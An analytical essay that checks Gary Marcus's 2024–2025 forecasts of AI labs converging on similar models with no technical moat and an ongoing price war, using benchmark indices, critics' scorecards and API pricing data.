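# Gary Marcus's 2025 forecast of many similar AI models and a continuing price war

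## What Marcus forecast and how his critics scored the earlier version

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. He sold a machine-learning company to Uber in 2016. He is now best known as a critic of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* quotes him calling AI "wildly overhyped".

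On 1 January 2025 Marcus published 25 predictions for the coming year. A few concerned the business prospects of the labs that train their own large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's DeepSeek. He expected the labs to converge on much the same product, hold no lasting technical lead, and make little or no profit. In February he added that price wars would continue.

Marcus did not write "seven to ten labs at GPT-4.5 level" about 2025, although people often condense his forecast to that phrase. Anyone scoring the forecast has to start from what he wrote.

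### The wording

The figure of 7-10 models comes from seven predictions for the end of 2024 that Marcus posted on X on 10 March 2024 and reprinted in a January 2025 essay. He expected "7-10 GPT-4 level models", GPT-4 being the OpenAI model that had led the field for a year. He also expected no massive advance, by which he meant no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. His other predictions were price wars, very little moat for anyone, no robust solution to hallucinations (false statements that models produce in a confident tone), modest lasting corporate adoption, and modest profits "split 7-10 ways". The last range seems to refer to companies rather than models, and Marcus never said whether he meant the two to be the same thing.

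Marcus was more careful in his forecast for 2025. *25 AI Predictions for 2025* (Marcus, 2025) made 17 predictions with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. He predicted with high confidence that profits from AI models would stay "modest or nonexistent", but exempted chip makers. He predicted with medium confidence that a technical moat would "continue to be elusive" and that the US and China would converge further on broadly similar models, with some European systems catching up to roughly the same place. With low confidence, he suggested that 2025 might pass without a "GPT-5 level" model, meaning a huge leap forward across the board, as judged by community consensus. A product would not meet that standard just by being named GPT-5.

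None of the 25 predictions gives a number of labs or models, and none mentions GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on 27 February 2025, eight weeks after the post. Marcus knew the model was coming, and in *AGI isn't coming in 2025* (Marcus, 2025) he passed on a remark from someone close to OpenAI that the world should expect it soon. But he did not use it as a standard for judging his forecast. The high-confidence group also includes three predictions that he had made an hour before OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024, but these don't help test the forecast either. Judging by the discussion in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect* (Marcus, 2024), they concern how people would receive o3 and where it would work reliably.

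The 25 predictions also don't include a price war. Marcus wrote in the post's review of 2024 that one was already under way, but his forecast that it would continue comes from *Grok 3 Hot Take*, his reaction to the demonstration of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. He wrote that OpenAI's moat "keeps diminishing, so price wars will continue", and that nobody except the chip maker Nvidia would make a profit. He gave no confidence level for the forecast.

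No later statement by Marcus in the popular wording has been found. The wording looks like a summary that updates his 2024 list, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-4.5 and models with labs. Marcus himself encouraged people to conflate the two lists. In *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can't reason* (Marcus, April 2025), he restated his 2024 predictions as many companies with similar models, essentially no moat, a price war and modest profits, and said this was exactly where things stood. In the same post he judged all 25 of his predictions for 2025 to be on track. The summary is therefore fair to the general direction of his thinking, but he can't be marked right or wrong on the "seven to ten" figure.

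### From similar methods to thin profits

The predictions all follow from one argument. In mid-2026, Marcus summarized it in *China catches up*, saying that the lack of a moat leads to more competitors, which leads to price wars, which make profits scarce. He dated the argument to the summer of 2023.

In business, a moat is whatever keeps rivals from taking a company's customers. A reply beneath the 2025 post, apparently by Marcus, describes a technical moat more narrowly, as knowing how to build something that nobody else can build in the next two or three years. By this definition, a lab that stays six months ahead of everybody has no technical moat, however much it earns from its lead.

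*OpenAI's Got 9.9 Problems, and Twitch Ain't One* (Marcus, 2024) gives his fullest early explanation of why no company would have a lasting advantage. He argued that the general principles for building large language models had become fairly well known in the industry, so Google was catching up, and Meta was close behind with free open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The labs also train on much the same data, which is more or less the entire internet. By January 2025 Marcus thought the methods were "too well understood" for anybody to gain a decisive lead, and he expected any new technical lead to last months or even weeks.

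Well-known methods explain how the followers catch up, but not why the leader fails to pull further ahead in the meantime. Marcus explains that with a second premise, his older claim that there are diminishing returns to scaling, the practice of improving models by adding data and computing power. If so, a rich lab cannot stay ahead simply by spending more. In November 2024, after reports that OpenAI's next model had improved less than expected, Marcus combined the two premises in *CONFIRMED*, arguing that everyone was landing in more or less the same place, which left nobody with a moat.

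This second premise looks easier to challenge than the first. Late in 2024 the labs found another way to use computing power. They began training reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering and use more computation per answer. OpenAI introduced its first, o1, in September 2024. Someone who believes in moats can cite it as proof that a leader can still pull away from its rivals. Marcus could point to DeepSeek's r1, released in January 2025, which he called a competitive though not fully adequate alternative.

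The argument moves from similar models to prices because a buyer who sees no difference between two products takes the cheaper one. That step needs conditions that Marcus mostly leaves unstated. *Up the Stack*, an essay on the economics of selling AI models, lists them: the models are largely undifferentiated, the leading labs have similar capital structures, customers can switch at little cost, and sellers can change their prices freely. Under these conditions, competition tends to push the price toward marginal cost, the cost of serving one more request. But the essay treats the industry's present state as transitional, and the conditions could lapse. If switching became expensive, two labs with equally good models could both charge well above cost.

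A lab's gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, before research, training and other expenses. If prices fall to the cost of serving customers, the gross margin is zero and no revenue is left to pay for the next model. Marcus gave estimates in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars for training GPT-4, and a rumoured figure of about a billion for GPT-5. Ma (2026) reported in *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* that Marcus has since compared the industry to airlines, citing small margins, intense competition, high expenses and dependence on hardware that somebody else makes.

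Two days before Marcus's 2025 forecast, Willison (2024) quoted the technology writer John Gruber, who also saw no technical moat in the field. Gruber likened OpenAI to Netscape, the browser company that investors in 1995 mistook for a way to bet on the internet.

### The dispute over the 2024 list

Marcus wrote that all seven of his predictions for 2024 were "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, which OpenAI had announced in December but not released.

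Two critics went through the list item by item and gave it much lower scores. Oliver Habryka did this in 2025 at Marcus's request. For each prediction, he wrote the opposite and asked which of the two better described what had happened. The other critic, who posts as lhl and thinks poorly of Marcus's recent commentary, had scored the first four items around the end of 2024.

| Prediction for the end of 2024 | Habryka | lhl |
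|---|---|---|
| 7-10 models at GPT-4 level | 0.35 | 1 |
| No massive advance | 0 | 0 |
| Price wars | 1 | 0.5 |
| Very little moat | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | – |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | – |
| Modest profits, split 7-10 ways | 0.1 | – |
| Total | 3.25 of 7 | 2 of 4 |

Habryka acknowledged that one could argue for four points out of seven, or at a stretch five. On the four items that both critics scored, Habryka's marks add up to 2.15 and lhl's to 2, but they gave the same mark on only one item.

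To check the number of models, Habryka used training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, as estimated by the research group Epoch AI. He listed 20 models from 2024 that had used about as much as GPT-4 or more, and thought there were others. They came from more than ten companies. He considered the prediction false as stated but thought it pointed at something real. lhl went by performance instead and named 13 models of GPT-4 class or better, not counting OpenAI's own, but still gave Marcus the full point. Thirteen is more than ten, but those models come from nine labs, and OpenAI makes ten, so the prediction holds if Marcus was counting labs. The two lists name 15 labs in total and have only six in common. Only Habryka's includes Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco, and only lhl's includes DeepSeek and Amazon.

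Marcus called Habryka's whole assessment uncharitable. He conceded that seven to ten had been an underestimate, but wanted credit for getting the direction right. As he remembered it, there were about two such models when he wrote the list, and people were surprised to hear that they would become widespread. His count was somewhat low. In *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, published two days before the list, Willison (2024) counted four new models from four vendors that scored near or above GPT-4, all released within the previous four weeks. Someone who had read that post would have been extending a trend that had already begun. The number would also have seemed less bold to some people than to others. Another participant in the exchange recalled that people in his circles had expected dozens of GPT-4-level models since mid-2023 because of Nvidia's production plans.

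Marcus was angriest about the score for his prediction of no massive advance. Both critics gave it zero because of the reasoning models. Habryka called them the biggest advance since roughly the transformer, the network design that underlies all large language models, and lhl described o3's test results as "out of this world". Marcus answered that he had named GPT-5 as an explicit yardstick when practically everybody thought it was imminent, and that it had not come. He is right that the prediction was risky, since in January 2024 a prediction market put the chance of a GPT-5 before January 2025 at 76%. But he wrote "no massive advance" and put GPT-5 in brackets after it. As others in the exchange noted, if GPT-5 is the whole test, OpenAI could have made the prediction false just by giving o1 that name. Half a point seems about right. The 2025 version avoids the naming problem by defining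 GPT-5 level by the size of the leap, but it relies on a community consensus that nobody measures.

On prices the critics saw nearly the same facts and marked them differently. Labs charge by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long, and publish list prices per million tokens, one for the text a customer sends in and usually a higher one for the text that comes back. To compare models, lhl used a blended price that weights three parts input to one part output:

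blended price = (3 × input price + output price) / 4

A model listed at $2 for input and $10 for output has a blended price of $4. By this measure, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens at launch. At the end of 2024, its successor GPT-4o cost $4.40, and DeepSeek V2.5, which lhl also put in the GPT-4 class, cost $0.175. The quality-adjusted price, meaning the lowest price for a fixed level of capability, had therefore fallen by more than 99%. But prices for frontier models, the most capable available at the time, had not fallen nearly as much. OpenAI's o1-preview cost $26.25 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus $30. lhl saw a cut-throat price war inside China and among companies that host open-weight models, but only steady, incremental cuts elsewhere, and so gave half a point. Habryka also noted that frontier models carried a premium, but he gave the full point and complained that Marcus had not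 defined "price war" well enough to judge.

Marcus's claim about moats was harder to score. Habryka leaned toward Marcus but observed that the leading companies had stayed the same for years and that each had so far held off its competitors, which would be odd if nothing protected them. lhl attributed their protection to capital, distribution, product development, execution and "gobs of compute". Marcus could still be right about 2025 even if all of that is true, because he had narrowed his forecast from "very little moat for anyone" in the 2024 list to no *technical* moat. The narrower claim is safer, but it supports his argument less, because a lab with no secret knowledge may still earn good money if it has the customers and the data centres.

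Habryka counted Nvidia's profits, and Marcus accused him of inventing his own definition. Marcus was right, because the dispute had always been about the companies that build models, as the exemption for chip makers in his 2025 post makes clear. But Habryka's other point still holds. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic looked unprofitable partly because they were spending so much on the next generation of models, which is different from losing money on every customer.

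In December 2025 Marcus scored himself again and found 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions correct. That count includes the prediction about profits but leaves out those he had made with less confidence. He had put medium confidence in his predictions that models would converge and that a moat would remain elusive, and low confidence in his prediction that there would be no GPT-5-level model. Price wars were never on the list. He did mention some of these topics in passing, calling GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August, underwhelming and writing that nobody had much of a technical moat. But many of the predictions he counted were fairly safe, such as the one that copyright lawsuits would continue. One reader of the 2025 list had guessed early on that people who expected fast progress would either agree with most of the items or find them too loosely worded to score.

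Marcus and his critics still disagree about whether many labs reached the same level of capability in 2025. Training compute and test results can give different lists of the labs that did. The two sides also disagree about whether prices fell because of competition, and whether prices fell at the frontier or only for the previous year's capabilities. Finally, they disagree about whether a lab could keep its customers and charge them more than they cost to serve if no lab had a technical moat.

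## Did the labs converge at GPT-4.5 level?

The popular summary, seven to ten labs at GPT-4.5 level, combines two claims, that many labs would reach similar capability and that they would stop there. Marcus made the first claim himself. The second follows from his belief in diminishing returns, and the closest he came to stating it was his low-confidence prediction that 2025 might pass without a GPT-5-level model.

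### What GPT-4.5 could do

OpenAI tried to make GPT-4.5 a better model mainly by scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) quotes notes by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had early access to the model, that put its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's. OpenAI did not train GPT-4.5 to reason before answering, although it had trained o1 to do so.

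The launch results in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) show how that omission hurt GPT-4.5's performance. They compare it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model that OpenAI had released four weeks earlier.

| Test (% correct) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
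| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding jobs) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |

Marcus, in *Hot take*, called GPT-4.5 mostly a "nothing burger" and took it as proof that pure scaling was failing. Kahn (2025) reports in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that OpenAI itself wrote in its technical paper that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, then deleted the line hours later. Two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI had originally meant the model to be GPT-5.

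Others rated GPT-4.5 more highly. OpenAI's testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's 57% to 63% of the time, depending on the kind of question. Karpathy found everything a little better in ways that were hard to point to, and remembered the same difficulty when comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. But when he asked the public to choose between answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, GPT-4o won four rounds out of five. The newsletter article *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reported 78% accuracy on questions about public figures, against 28% for GPT-4o, and concluded that making models bigger could still improve them. "Nothing burger" seems fair for mathematics and bug fixing, where a small reasoning model did far better, but is less fair for factual knowledge, where one would expect more pretraining to help.

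### Counting the labs

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers nearly all the labs, so it can be used to count how many reached GPT-4.5 level. It combines scores from dozens of tests into a single number. For each test, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its level on the index. This allows an old model to be compared with a new one that gets nearly everything right on the older tests. The unit is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Epoch's September 2026 data, GPT-4 scores 126.2 and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 (90% interval 134.9 to 139.4).

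By this measure, three labs had models that scored higher than GPT-4.5 before it came out. OpenAI had o1, which scored 142.7, Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet three days earlier, and DeepSeek had released R1 in January. The table gives Epoch's scores for these and other labs, with each lab's best model of 2025 in the third column.

| Lab | Earlier models | Best by the end of 2025 | Distance from GPT-4.5 |
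|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 (147.1), GPT-5 (150.0) | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | +17.4 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6) | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | +15.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141.8) | Claude Opus 4.5 (150.0) | +12.3 |
| xAI | Grok 3 (139.1) | Grok 4 (146.9) | +9.3 |
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 (133.1), R1 (139.7) | V3.2 (146.5) | +8.8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (140.6) | Kimi K2 Thinking (146.1) | +8.5 |
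| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Max (133.4) | Qwen3-235B Thinking (144.8) | +7.1 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 (141.3) | GLM-4.7 (143.9) | +6.3 |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 3.1 (127.7) | Mistral Medium 3 (135.3) | −2.3 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout (130.5) | Llama 4 Maverick (133.0) | −4.6 |

By December 2025, eight labs had models that scored above GPT-4.5. Even the lowest, Z.ai's, beat it by more than the uncertainty in the scores. A generous count would add Mistral, whose uncertainty interval overlaps GPT-4.5's, making nine. An even more generous count would add Meta, whose interval barely overlaps, making ten. The true total may be higher, because Epoch's data has no late-2025 scores for some other labs, including Amazon and the Chinese company MiniMax. If "at GPT-4.5 level" means at least that good, seven to ten is about right.

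If "GPT-4.5 level" means *near* GPT-4.5, far fewer labs qualify. Only Mistral and Meta finished the year within five points of it, and both were below. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic finished at least as far above GPT-4.5 as GPT-4.5 is above GPT-4, a gap of 11.4 points.

Counts based on a single test are less complete and can differ from test to test. All the models below easily beat GPT-4.5, which scored 71.4% on GPQA and 38% on SWE-bench Verified. For GPQA, Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which virgildotcodes posted to the forum Hacker News as *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, lists 91.9% for that model, 88.1% for GPT-5.1 and 83.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Epoch AI measured Grok 4 at 87%. For SWE-bench Verified, Neowin's *OpenAI announces GPT-4.5, its largest and most knowledgeable model yet* reported 62.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reported 74.9% for GPT-5.

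The choice of test matters more for the models of early 2025. On a coding test called Aider polyglot, GPT-4.5 scored 45% and DeepSeek V3 48%, as Willison noted. By that test, DeepSeek had reached GPT-4.5 level two months before GPT-4.5 came out, although V3 is 4.5 points behind it on Epoch's index. On SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, OpenAI's o1 scored 47% and GPT-4.5 62.5%. A count based on SimpleQA would therefore have left out o1, even though it was far better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics.

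Training compute, which Habryka used to count GPT-4-level models, gives the strangest answer. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the threshold for GPT-4.5 level would be ten times that. In the estimates that accompany its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Grok 4 passes the threshold with about 5 × 10²⁶. GPT-5 used about a third of the threshold amount, and DeepSeek's R1 about a fiftieth. Compute was a rough guide to capability in 2024 but no longer was by 2025.

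### How far the leaders moved, and how far apart the labs were

The best score on Epoch's index rose 12.4 points during 2025, from 142.7 to 155.1. That gain is slightly larger than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released almost two years apart.

A forecaster's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence gives Gemini 3 Pro's score as 154 and recent growth as 15.5 points a year. Both match the figures Epoch AI published at the time, which were 153.99 and 15.46 points a year since April 2024, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18. Epoch has since revised its scores, but the revision makes little difference. In the September 2026 data, Gemini 3 Pro is at 153.1 and the leading models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The same forecaster had expected even more progress in 2025 and overestimated scores on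 nearly every individual test.

The labs did not stop at GPT-4.5 level, and whether they became more alike depends on the starting date. When Marcus published his forecast, OpenAI's o1 was 7.5 points ahead of the best model from any other lab. A year later OpenAI's lead over Google was 2 points, and even that lead is uncertain because Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, ranked Gemini 3 Pro first in November. The gap between the first and fifth labs also shrank, from 11.6 points to 8.6. But in August 2024, just before o1-preview, five labs had been within 3 points of each other. Reasoning models then widened the gaps, and in 2025 the other labs partly caught up.

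Marcus also named the US, China and Europe in his prediction, and this part held up less well. The best Chinese model was 9.6 points behind the best American one at the start of 2025. The gap fell to 3 points when DeepSeek released R1, but was back up to 8.6 by the end of the year. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December, was roughly level with OpenAI's o3 from April, a lag of seven and a half months. Europe did not catch up, and France's Mistral ended the year nearly 20 points behind the leader.

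A single index can also make models look more alike than they are. Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking are only 4 points apart on Epoch's index. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of programming task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Its estimates, which Epoch reproduces, are 289 minutes for Claude and 54 minutes for Kimi, a difference that matters to a company that wants to hand over half a day's work. The uncertainty is large (the interval for Claude runs from under two hours to more than twenty), but the two intervals don't overlap.

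### GPT-5 and the missing leap

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Marcus's *GPT-5* called the model "just the latest incremental advance", barely better than Grok 4 from the month before and worse on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles. Benchmark results largely support that comparison. GPT-5 was 3 points ahead of Grok 4 on Epoch's index and one point behind on GPQA, and it scored 10% on ARC-AGI-2 against Grok 4's 16%. Wildeford's *GPT-5* also found that the model's gain on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was in line with the existing trend.

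GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 looks enormous, at 23.8 points on the index. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5 could complete tasks 25 times as long as GPT-4 could, while GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 by a factor of 36. By this measure, the gain was similar in size to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which Marcus himself says was widely seen as a radical advance.

The difference is that this gain came in stages. OpenAI's GPT-4o was at 129.4 in November 2024. The release of o1 raised the company's best score to 142.7, and o3 and o3-pro raised it to 147.5 by June 2025. GPT-5 then added only 2.5 points. More than half of the total gain came between GPT-4o and o1.

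Marcus had partly allowed for this, writing that 2025 might instead bring models like o1, which would be very good where developers could generate high-quality training data but only incrementally better than GPT-4 elsewhere. Newport makes much the same argument in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, comparing reasoning training to tuning up a car rather than building a more powerful one. Epoch's index can't fully test this argument, because most tests need checkable answers, and reasoning training works best on tasks that have them. Still, the gain extends across science, mathematics, software and long programming tasks, so it is hard to call narrow.

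There was no measured "community consensus," so Marcus cited a petition by 3,000 users, many angry posts, and a prediction market on which company would have the best model at the end of August. OpenAI's chances in that market fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. The petition asked for an older model back. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* explains that some of the anger was about OpenAI making GPT-5 the only choice in ChatGPT without notice, and about the failure at launch of the component that picks between quick answers and reasoning. The market compared OpenAI with its rivals, so it is weak evidence of how much GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.

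Other observers reached different verdicts. The newsletter *AISN #61* called GPT-5 state of the art in most respects, and Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* blamed inflated expectations for the idea that progress had hit a wall. The prediction also covered every model of 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, but Marcus mentioned only GPT-5 when he reviewed the year in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*. As worded, the prediction holds, because there was no consensus that a huge leap had taken place. It would probably have held however capable the models became, as long as the labs released their improvements every few months.

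Marcus did concede one mistake. He had been sure that OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something remarkable.

### The field in 2026

By August 2026, 13 labs had models above GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's index. Meta had joined them in April with Muse Spark, at 152.6, and Mistral later that month with a model at 142.5, about where o1 had been sixteen months earlier. The top score also kept rising. It is 173 in a later update of the index, on Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* page, compared with the 169 that Planned Obsolescence forecast for the end of 2026. That is about 35 points above GPT-4.5, or three times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The idea that the labs would level off near GPT-4.5 was wrong within months, and later releases have added to the evidence against it.

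Marcus's prediction that the labs would stay close together has been much more accurate. In Epoch AI's September data, Anthropic led with Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, less than a point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and Google's best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 157.1. The gap between the first and fifth labs had shrunk to 6.1 points, from 8.6 at the end of 2025.

The Chinese labs also came closer. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek's V3.2 was seven and a half months behind OpenAI. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was a little over four months behind, and its score of 157.3 was slightly above Google's best. Open-weight models had a similar lag in late 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which Epoch AI lists as open-weight, came out that November and scored a point below o3, which was almost seven months old.

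Artificial Analysis has at times put Chinese models closer to the leading models than Epoch does. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Z.ai's GLM-5 was one point behind GPT-5.2, at 50 to 51. Epoch puts the two 7 points apart, or about six months of progress at the recent pace.

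## Was there a price war in 2025?

A price war is a series of price cuts companies make to take customers from rivals or keep their own. There were some such cuts in 2025, but they were patchy. Marcus's forecast that price wars would continue was about half right for list prices. It fits quality-adjusted prices much better, though those would have fallen a lot even without a price war. There is little sign of a price war in what customers paid per task.

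The price per token can fall while the cost of a job rises, because labs bill a reasoning model's intermediate steps as output. A customer who sends 10,000 tokens to GPT-4o and gets 1,000 back pays 3.5 cents, at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-5's input price is lower, at $1.25 per million, and its output price is the same. But if it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer for the same job, the customer pays 11.25 cents.

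### List prices

The blended price from lhl's analysis makes the year's prices easier to compare. For GPT-4.5 it is (3 × 75 + 150) / 4 = $93.75, and for GPT-5 it is (3 × 1.25 + 10) / 4 = $3.44. Prices in the table are in dollars per million tokens, and Google's are for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens.

| Date | Model | Input | Output | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | 15.00 | 60.00 | 26.25 |
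| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 0.55 | 2.19 | 0.96 |
| February | GPT-4.5 | 75.00 | 150.00 | 93.75 |
| April | OpenAI o3, at launch | 10.00 | 40.00 | 17.50 |
| May | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.00 | 15.00 | 6.00 |
| June | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.25 | 10.00 | 3.44 |
| June | OpenAI o3, after the cut | 2.00 | 8.00 | 3.50 |
| August | Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.00 | 75.00 | 30.00 |
| August | GPT-5 | 1.25 | 10.00 | 3.44 |
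| September | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| November | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.00 | 12.00 | 4.50 |
| November | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 10.00 |
| December | GPT-5.2 | 1.75 | 14.00 | 4.81 |

The case for a price war begins with DeepSeek, which launched R1 at about a twenty-seventh of the price of o1, which scored only 3 points higher on Epoch's index. OpenAI priced o3 a third below o1 in April, then cut o3's price by 80% on 10 June. Willison (2025) called the cut "a pretty huge shake-up in LLM pricing" and noted that o3 now cost less than GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. In August OpenAI launched GPT-5 at the same price as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and about a ninth of the price of Anthropic's Opus 4.1. Willison described the pricing as "aggressively competitive". DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half in September, and in November Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 at a third of the price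 of Opus 4.1.

GPT-4.5 is the clearest exception. It cost 21 times as much as GPT-4o and, as Willison noted at launch, far more than o1. But OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* now points developers to GPT-4.1 or o3, which each cost about 1/27 as much. Because OpenAI soon abandoned the experiment, it is weak evidence that labs could charge what they liked.

Claude Sonnet's pricing is better evidence against a price war. Anthropic charged a blended $6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and for Sonnet 4 in May 2025, and the price guide *AI API Pricing October 2026* (2026) lists Sonnet 4.6 at the same rate. Customers got a better model for the same price each time, but Anthropic didn't lower the price in response to the o3 cut. Eight weeks after that cut, it released Opus 4.1 at the old Opus price.

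Some new models also cost more than the ones they replaced. GPT-5.2 cost 40% more than GPT-5.1, and Gemini 3 Pro cost 31% more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had cost 57% more than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even DeepSeek's regular price for V3, $0.48, was nearly three times what it had charged for V2.5. In August, the headline of All Global News' *GPT-5 Pricing* suggested that OpenAI's low price could trigger a price war, so one may not have been clearly under way by then.

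The blended list price of the top-scoring model on Epoch's index more than doubled over the year, from $26.25 for o1 at the start to $57.75 for GPT-5.2 Pro at the end. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-5.2 Pro at $21 for input and $168 for output. Pro models use extra computation on each answer, so OpenAI's standard flagship is a fairer comparison. Its price fell by 82% from o1 to GPT-5.2. All of that drop had happened by June, and the price rose in December.

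Several labs made large price cuts in 2025, and OpenAI and DeepSeek made more than one. But the cuts didn't spread through the market, and rivals seldom responded with their own cuts within weeks, so the forecast gets about half marks on the price war.

### The price of a fixed capability

The quality-adjusted price fell much more consistently. To measure it, Epoch AI took six tests and a series of score thresholds, such as GPT-4's score on GPQA. For each threshold it listed the models that scored at least that high and kept those that were cheaper than every earlier one. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of price over time:

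log(price) = a − b × time

With natural logarithms and time in years, the price falls by a factor of e^b each year. The lowest price for a model reaching GPT-4's score on GPQA fell from $37.50 in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024, when Microsoft's small model Phi 4 reached that score. On the fitted line, the price falls by a factor of 40 each year.

Across all the tests and thresholds, Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. When it dropped the data from before 2024, the median rose to 200. The newest model in the data is Gemini 2.0 Flash, from February 2025, so these figures are weak evidence about the rest of that year. Epoch AI also left out reasoning models, whose long outputs make prices per token misleading. It used only 36 distinct prices, so a few unusually cheap models could strongly affect the steepest estimates.

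*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) covers April 2024 to autumn 2025 and includes reasoning models. The researchers measured the price of running an entire test (the number of tokens a model used multiplied by the price per token). Counting only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, they estimated that the price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. On GPQA, it fell by a factor of about 31 a year for the best group of models and 1.7 for the weakest. They had too little data on software engineering to rule out the possibility that the price didn't fall at all.

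The lower estimate seems the better guide to 2025, since it covers most of the year and counts the extra tokens, but it is still a very fast decline. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) tracked prices by market tier instead of at a fixed level of capability and found a much slower decline. The price of economy models halved every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years. Labs seem to have used much of their progress to offer better models at a similar price, as Anthropic did with Sonnet.

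Using GPT-4.5 as the starting point can exaggerate the fall in prices. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 nano, its smallest GPT-5 model, at a blended price of $0.14. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), it scored 71.2% on GPQA, almost exactly GPT-4.5's score. But when GPT-4.5 came out, DeepSeek's R1 already cost only $0.96 and scored slightly above it on Epoch's index. The price fell about sevenfold from R1 to GPT-5 nano, compared with 680-fold from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 nano in under six months.

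Epoch AI thought shrinking profit margins might explain some of the fall in prices but found no clear evidence of it. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate out the effect of competition by looking at open-weight models. Competing hosts of these models can't charge much more than their costs, so a fall in price should mostly reflect better technology. Prices for closed models fell only slightly faster. After allowing for both competition and cheaper hardware, the researchers attributed a roughly threefold fall in price each year to better algorithms.

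Competition may still have made a difference, since a lab without serious rivals could have kept more of the savings for itself. If a lab's prices fall about as fast as those of open-weight models, it is behaving much as Marcus argued a company without a moat must. In its year-end review, *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), Epoch AI took the falling prices as a sign of both a more competitive market and large gains in efficiency. "Price war" is a misleading name for a decline that came mostly from technology, but Marcus had the direction right on this measure.

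### What customers paid per task

A buyer cares most about the cost of getting a job done. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) gives a formula for it:

cost per completed task = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) × expected attempts

A lab can therefore raise or cut its list price without the cost of the work moving in the same direction. GPT-5's output price was 25% higher than o3's after the June cut, but OpenAI reported that GPT-5 used 22% fewer output tokens than o3 on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software bugs. The output tokens for that test therefore cost about the same with either model (1.25 × 0.78 = 0.975).

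Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running a test, regardless of how well the model did, stayed flat or rose even as the price of achieving any given score fell sharply. For some models, a single run of SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars. The newer models were larger and reasoned for longer, which offset the savings.

Researchers who test models want the newest ones, so their bills probably rose more than those of a company with routine work. A company content with the previous year's quality could have saved a great deal. But customers who kept moving to the best model got better results in 2025, not smaller bills, so the forecast fails on this measure.

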